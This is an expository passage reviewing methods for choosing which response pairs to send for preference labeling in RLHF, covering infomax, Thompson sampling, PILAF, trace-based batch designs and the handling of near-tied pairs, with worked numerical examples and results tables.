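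The results therefore don't show that infomax fell behind by selecting near-ties. The variance of the predicted preference is 0.0002, 0.043, 0.088 and 0.0007 for pairs P1 to P4, so infomax would choose P1, the known near-tie, last. Its weakness is that it can use labels on poor responses whose rewards are uncertain. The winning method is more likely than infomax to compare two excellent responses that are almost equal. It might do better still if it also considered the size of the possible loss, but the experiment didn't test such a rule.

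Dwaracherla and colleagues follow one fairly close pair through training. The simulated annotator preferred the first response 57.5% of the time, a reward gap of 0.30. After 40,000 labels, the reward model trained with double Thompson sampling favored the first response, while the one trained with Boltzmann exploration favored the second. Ordering such a pair with 95% confidence from labels on the pair itself would take about 120 labels. The double Thompson sampling model had none, because the prompt came from the evaluation set, so it learned the order entirely from labels on other prompts. This is only one example, chosen as an illustration.

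### When users see the questions

Near-ties can have another advantage if the people comparing the responses are also using them. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a live service, where every response shown to a user should be good, from paid annotation, where only the final policy matters. For a live service, it defines the regret of a question as the best response's reward minus the average reward of the two responses shown. Comparing the best response with one that is worse by 0.01 gives a regret of 0.005, while comparing it with one that is worse by 4 gives a regret of 2.

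A developer might therefore ask users to compare near-tied responses among the best ones, because the questions do almost no harm, even though the answers tell her little. That reason doesn't apply to paid annotators. According to the same paper, double Thompson sampling was designed for the live setting, but Dwaracherla and colleagues evaluated it by the standard of paid annotation. The paper's own method, SEA, has a version of Thompson sampling for each setting and updates the language model as labels arrive. On a summarization task, SEA needed fewer labels than two other methods that actively choose questions.

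### The variance rule with a changing policy

In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues kept the language model fixed throughout training. Several of the same researchers later applied the same variance rule to a policy that changed as it learned. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), the current policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, and the rule selects the pair whose predicted preference varies most across 100 small networks. After every 64 labels, the method updates both the reward model and the policy, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The annotator is again simulated, this time based on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

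With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary offline training with 200,000. The comparison includes two changes, because the offline method drew all its responses from the starting policy and also chose them at random. Asghari and colleagues tested two methods in between:

| Method | Policy that writes the responses | How it chooses the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | At random |
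| Periodic | Policy retrained after every 25,600 labels | At random |
| Online | Policy updated after every 64 labels | At random |
| Information-directed | Policy updated after every 64 labels | Highest variance |

The difference between the offline and online methods shows the effect of updating the policy, while the last two methods differ mainly in how they choose questions. The periodic method helps little in this comparison because it hasn't yet retrained the policy at 20,000 labels. The last two methods also use different reward networks, but Asghari and colleagues report that the more complex kind didn't improve the other methods, so question choice is the likelier cause of the difference. All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and information-directed selection improved the results further. But the intermediate results appear only as curves, and the tenfold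 saving comes from both changes together, so it shouldn't all be credited to question selection.

Part of the gain also depends on a change to the training. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to the signal that sets how much the policy raises or lowers a response's probability.

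Without the constant, the signal is the predicted probability that the response beats its rival, minus one half. It is 0.025 for a predicted gap of 0.1 and 0.49 for a gap of 5, so near-ties push the policy about a twentieth as hard as lopsided pairs do. Group normalization with two responses would push equally hard on both. This training method therefore limits the damage from misordering a near-tie, however the developer chooses questions.

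The variance rule works well here after falling behind in 2024, possibly because a policy that keeps improving writes fewer poor responses, which leaves fewer pairs like D and E for the rule to select. If so, updating the policy would prevent much of the query-policy misalignment that Hu and colleagues found in robots. But the two studies also used different models, prompts and training methods, which could explain the difference. The later study didn't include double Thompson sampling, so a policy-aware rule might have saved even more labels.

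Asghari and colleagues also looked at the pairs the rule ranked lowest before any training. One prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The lowest-ranked pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the highest-ranked pair was "positive" and "Neutral." For a reading-comprehension prompt, the lowest-ranked pair was two almost identically worded sentences. In both lowest-ranked pairs, the responses were near-duplicates and every network gave them similar scores, so the networks' predictions hardly varied. The rule can therefore avoid near-duplicates without a separate filter. It would still select two different but equally good answers if the networks' predictions differed on which was better.

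### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method with one million labels would match offline training with one billion, a gain of 1,000 times. This figure is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to the results of each method, where $w$ is the win rate over the starting policy, $n$ is the number of labels, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The experiments had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so the projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels.

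The projected gain is very sensitive to the exponents. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at one million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at one million labels would be about 230. The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%. In the 2024 experiments, all the curves seemed to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of their reward models. The tenfold gain was measured, though with simulated annotators, whereas the thousandfold gain is only projected and shouldn't carry much weight in labeling decisions.

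### Making the preference loss follow the true objective

The methods so far choose from responses that a policy has already written. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) instead changes how the policy writes them. It is motivated by a mismatch in DPO and similar methods. The developer wants to maximize the regularized objective, but the training loss only measures how well the policy predicts labels, and improving one doesn't always improve the other equally.

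Let $\Delta^*$ be a pair's true reward gap and $\hat\Delta$ the gap implied by the current policy. For each pair, the gradient of the true objective is proportional to the error in the gap, $\Delta^* - \hat\Delta$. The gradient of the preference loss is proportional to the error in the predicted label, $\sigma(\Delta^*) - \sigma(\hat\Delta)$. The logistic function is steep near zero and almost flat for large gaps, so two equally large errors in the gap can produce very different gradients of the preference loss.

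| True gap | Gap implied by the policy | Error in the gap | Error in the predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.231 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.011 |

If both pairs appear equally often, training on labels gives an error on the first pair about 20 times as much weight as an error on the second. Under the true objective, the two errors should count equally if the policy produces the responses equally often. Ordinary preference training therefore gives too much weight to pairs that look close and too little to pairs with a large predicted gap.

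PILAF, short for Policy-Interpolated Learning for Aligned Feedback, corrects this by changing how often each pair appears. Besides the current policy $\pi$, it uses an optimistic version and a conservative version:

$$\pi^+(y) \propto \pi(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)} \qquad\qquad \pi^-(y) \propto \pi(y)\,e^{-\hat r(y)}$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward implied by the current policy. Some pairs consist of two responses from $\pi$, and the others of one response from $\pi^+$ and one from $\pi^-$. In the theoretical version, which also weights each prompt, the combined weight of a pair is proportional to

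$$\pi(y)\,\pi(y')\left(2 + e^{\hat\Delta} + e^{-\hat\Delta}\right)$$

The expression in parentheses equals $1/[p(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the predicted preference probability. For small errors, the error in the predicted label is about $p(1-p)$ times the error in the gap. The two factors cancel, so the gradient of the preference loss points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the true objective. In the table's example, the first pair would receive a push 1.4 times as strong as the second, instead of 20 times.

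The theoretical version therefore selects pairs that look close less often than ordinary sampling does. A pair with a predicted gap of 2 has 2.4 times the weight of a predicted tie, and a pair with a gap of 4 has 14 times the weight. Feng and colleagues say that preference labels are most informative when the two responses are similar in quality. This is compatible with selecting such pairs less often, because each label on a near-tie provides more information, so fewer are needed to give the pair its proper influence on the policy. Feng and colleagues add that the two responses should also differ strongly in how they affect the model's parameters, which is true of a trade-off tie but not of a near-duplicate.

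The same cancellation reduces the statistical error. The labels provide information about each direction of the parameters in proportion to how sensitive the objective is to that direction, so the estimates are most precise where errors would lower the objective most. Feng and colleagues prove that, with many labels, the loss in the objective is at most on the order of the number of parameters divided by the number of labels.

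In practice, PILAF is simpler. Half the time it draws both responses from the current policy, and otherwise it draws one from an optimistic version of that policy and one from a conservative version. At each token, the optimistic version moves the current policy's scores slightly further from those of the starting policy, and the conservative version moves them slightly closer. PILAF needs about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary sampling to generate a pair, but no additional labels.

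### PILAF's results

Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless prompts with $\beta = 0.1$, using another reward model in place of human annotators. In the first experiment, they labeled a complete set of new responses before each round of training. They compared methods in the second round because all three policies are identical in the first. In another experiment, they collected new labels at every training step. The objective in the table is the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence.

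| Source of the two responses | Reward, rounds | KL, rounds | Objective, rounds | Reward, every step | KL, every step | Objective, every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Highest and lowest implied reward out of eight | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
| One from the current policy, one from the starting policy | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.5 | −8.07 |
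| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

(The paper prints −8.96 instead of −8.07 for the third method in the last column, which doesn't match its own figures for reward and KL divergence.)

PILAF had the highest reward and the best objective value in both experiments. When training was done in rounds, it reached the other methods' final rewards with around 40% less training, and therefore fewer labels. It also did better than ordinary sampling when training began from a policy that had overfitted an older dataset.

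Much of PILAF's gain came from staying closer to the starting policy. With new labels at every step, PILAF improved the objective by 0.69 compared with ordinary sampling, but only 0.08 of this was additional reward. With training in rounds, additional reward accounted for 0.36 of the 1.38 improvement. The value of this improvement again depends on why the developer wants to penalize distance from the starting policy. The experiments didn't include a rule based on reward uncertainty, so they don't show whether PILAF is better than infomax or double Thompson sampling.

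### Weighting features by the policy's spread

PILAF collects labels during training, but many developers send annotators one large batch before training begins. Han and colleagues study which pairs that batch should contain. In their setup, the starting policy generates several responses to each prompt, and a design sets the probability of drawing each possible pair of responses. The developer draws pairs according to the design, has them labeled, and trains a policy on them with DPO.

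Their criterion is to choose the design $D$ that minimizes

$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(I\,\Sigma_D^{+}\right)$$

The design covariance $\Sigma_D$ measures how widely the chosen pairs differ in each direction of the model's features. Up to a constant, it is the average outer product of each pair's feature difference with itself. Its pseudoinverse $\Sigma_D^{+}$ is the ordinary inverse in the directions that comparisons can reveal, and zero in the others. A large value in a direction means that the labels leave much uncertainty there. The policy's Fisher information is $I$. For a linear model, it equals the covariance of the features over the policy's responses, averaged over prompts. The trace of the product adds up the uncertainty in every direction, weighted by how much the policy's responses vary in that direction.

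The reasoning has two steps:

1. Near the optimum, the loss in the regularized objective, which equals $\beta$ times a KL divergence, is roughly a quadratic function of the error in the parameters. $I$ gives the weight of each direction.
2. With $n$ labels, the covariance of this error is roughly proportional to $\Sigma_D^{+}/n$. Multiplying the two matrices and taking the trace gives the expected loss, apart from a constant.

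Han and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the loss is at most a constant times this quantity divided by $n$. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, with a different constant, on the loss of any method that learns from those labels, averaged over the possible true parameters. So no training method can make up for a design with a poor trace by more than a constant factor.

The earlier example has one weight for length and one for accuracy. If the policy's responses have a variance of 0.04 in length and 1 in accuracy, the criterion for one label in total is 0.04 divided by the share of labels on length, plus 1 divided by the share on accuracy.

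| Share on length | Share on accuracy | Length term | Accuracy term | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.08 | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| 4% | 96% | 1.04 | 1.04 | 2.08 |
| 17% | 83% | 0.24 | 1.20 | 1.44 |

The first row is the D-optimal design, which does not depend on the policy. The second divides the labels in proportion to the policy's variance and does no better, because it leaves the length weight too uncertain. The best shares are proportional to the square roots of the variances and reduce the trace by 31% in this example, so the same number of labels gives a better policy. Errors in the length weight still affect the policy slightly, but less than errors in the accuracy weight, because the responses hardly differ in length.

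The criterion depends on the features of the two responses and on the policy's spread, but not on the gap between their rewards, so it gives the developer no reason to discard all near-ties. It separates useful ties from useless ones without first identifying either as a tie. The tie between thoroughness and brevity can have a high weight if the policy's responses often involve that trade-off. A pair of near-duplicates has a low weight because the difference between their features is tiny.

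Han and colleagues' method doesn't favor near-ties either. Like Mukherjee and colleagues, they leave out the factor $p(1-p)$, so a pair with a gap of 4 counts as much as a tie with the same feature difference. The developer may have no better option before collecting labels, since she doesn't yet know the gaps.

She also doesn't know the optimal policy yet, so she has to calculate $I$ from the starting policy. Han and colleagues prove that this substitution increases the trace by at most a constant factor, but the factor depends on how far apart the two policies are. For example, if training removes most of the variation in length, the original design will have devoted too many labels to length.

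### Tests of the trace criterion

Han and colleagues first used invented rewards that followed the theory exactly. In one test, they made the rewards of all the responses close together, so that many comparisons were near-ties. As in their simulation with shared weights, the design clearly beat uniform sampling, which beat sampling from the starting policy. The design did almost as well when calculated from the starting policy as from the true optimum. The choice of which close pairs to label therefore made a large difference, even though none of the pairs had a large reward gap.

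They then ran two tests on film reviews from IMDb, with GPT-2-large as the policy and a sentiment classifier as the reward. In the first, the policy wrote two responses for each of 1,000 prompts, and the design selected 175 pairs. The baseline used the first 175 pairs. In the second, the policy wrote eight responses for each of 175 prompts, and the design picked one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt. The baseline used the first two responses. In both tests, the policies trained on the selected pairs achieved a better balance of reward and KL divergence than the baselines. They repeated the first test 30 times and the second 80 times, so the improvement is unlikely to come from luck in the choice of responses.

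In the largest test, Han and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on subsets of 160,800 labeled pairs from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, chosen either arbitrarily or by their design. GPT-4.1 judged whether the policy's responses were better than the ones people had preferred in the dataset. The detailed results cover subsets with half and 60% of the pairs, and the design gave higher win rates at both sizes and at all three levels of randomness in the policy's output. The pairs were already labeled, so the test was about which labels to keep for training rather than which to collect, but the design didn't use the labels to choose pairs.

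These results support planning a batch of comparisons instead of taking whichever pairs come first. They are weaker evidence that the policy should influence the plan, because the baselines didn't include a D-optimal or G-optimal design, either of which would also avoid near-duplicates and spread the labels over more features. Part of the improvement might have come from this wider spread. Rerunning the method with $I$ replaced by an identity matrix, which weights every feature direction equally, could show how much the policy weighting adds.

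### Mixing strong rivals with uncertain ones

A developer who isn't sure whether to prioritize uncertainty or strong responses can combine the two. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, first estimate the uncertainty in the last layer of the reward model. They draw a plausible reward for each candidate and take the highest as the first response. The rule then chooses its rival by combining two scores:

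$$J_\alpha = \alpha\,S_{\text{strong}} + (1-\alpha)\,S_{\text{variance}}$$

$S_{\text{strong}}$ is high if the rival is also a strong candidate, and $S_{\text{variance}}$ is high if the outcome of the comparison is very uncertain. The method first puts both scores on a common scale. With $\alpha = 1$, it compares two strong responses, which will often be near-ties. With $\alpha = 0$, it picks the rival with the most uncertain chance of winning. Even then, one of the two responses is a plausible winner, so this rule wouldn't compare D with E, whereas infomax might.

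Cercola and colleagues tested the rule with Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and used another reward model as the annotator. The table shows how often the trained reward model predicted the annotator's choice on new prompts.

| Weight $\alpha$ on strong rivals | 1,400 labels, average of three runs | Standard deviation | 3,500 labels, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 0.1 | 58.7% |
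| 0.2 | 58.5% | 0.8 | 58.9% |
| 0.5 | 59.7% | 1.4 | 61.6% |
| 0.8 | 57.7% | 2.6 | 61.5% |
| 1 | 59.3% | 0.1 | 63.5% |
| Random pairs | 56.1% | 2.2 | 54.9% |

With 1,400 labels, the weight hardly mattered. The best mixture beat the pure variance rule by 0.1 percentage points, far less than the variation between runs. With 3,500 labels, accuracy was highest when the rule considered only strong rivals. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration becomes less useful once the reward model is fairly accurate. This would fit the earlier result that infomax did well at first and then fell behind.

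The evidence for such a shift is weak, however. The larger test was a single run with 1,000 test pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points from the test set alone, and training adds more variation. In a separate test of finding the minimum of a two-variable function, an equal mixture needed the fewest questions over 38 runs. Together, the results suggest that a fixed weight is unlikely to be best for every task and every number of labels.

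The language-model tests also don't show which weight would produce the best policy, because they measured only the reward model's accuracy. Somewhat surprisingly, comparing strong responses raised overall accuracy. A test with best-of-N sampling might show a larger benefit, or it might show that many of the additional labels went to near-ties among the best responses, whose order hardly affected the reward.

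### Removing close pairs from the training data

A developer who believes near-ties don't matter can also remove pairs with a small predicted or reported difference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* both describe tests that left out close comparisons, and their figures on annotators' consistency suggest that the remaining labels are cleaner. But a developer might remove a pair because its label is unreliable or because the gap is unimportant, and a better result after the removal wouldn't show which reason explains the improvement.

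Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs with a reward gap of 0.1 and 1,000 with a gap of 2, and each pair has one label. On average, 475 labels in the first group and 119 in the second favor the worse response. If the developer removes the first group, she removes 80% of the wrong labels. But if she had followed every label, those 475 mistakes would have caused only 17% of the total regret. Her policy might improve because the data contain fewer wrong labels, or stay the same because the missing pairs had little effect on reward. Either result would fit the claim that near-ties can be ignored.

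A single label on a near-tied pair can also teach the policy a false preference. DPO lowers its loss on a pair by widening the implied gap in favor of the labeled winner, and a flexible enough policy can keep widening it even if the responses are equally good. With 100 labels on the same near-tie, roughly half would favor each response, and the loss would be lowest at a small gap. The additional labels could therefore prevent the false preference, which matters for a policy that spreads its probability across responses. Removing the pair also prevents it, but discards any information the comparison could have provided about other pairs.

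A filter based on predicted gaps also removes unresolved pairs. It would discard P2 along with P1, although P2 could easily have a large true gap. If the policy gets worse after filtering, the cause could be the loss of pairs like P2 rather than true near-ties.

A developer could distinguish between these explanations by training three policies on the same wide-gap pairs. The first would get no near-ties, the second would get near-ties with one label each, and the third would get the same near-ties with 100 labels each. All three would need the same amount of training.

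- If the third policy is better than the first, the near-ties contain something useful.
- If the first and third are equally good and both beat the second, the harm came from noisy single labels.
- If all three are equally good, neither the noise nor the gaps mattered for this policy.

Collecting 100 human labels on each of 1,000 near-ties would require 100,000 labels. Simulated annotators like those of Dwaracherla and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues would make the test inexpensive. Their simulators calculate the exact preference probability before drawing a label, so a researcher could identify the true near-ties and train on that probability, which is equivalent to having unlimited labels. She could then repeat the test separately for near-duplicates and trade-off ties, and measure the reward and KL divergence of each policy.
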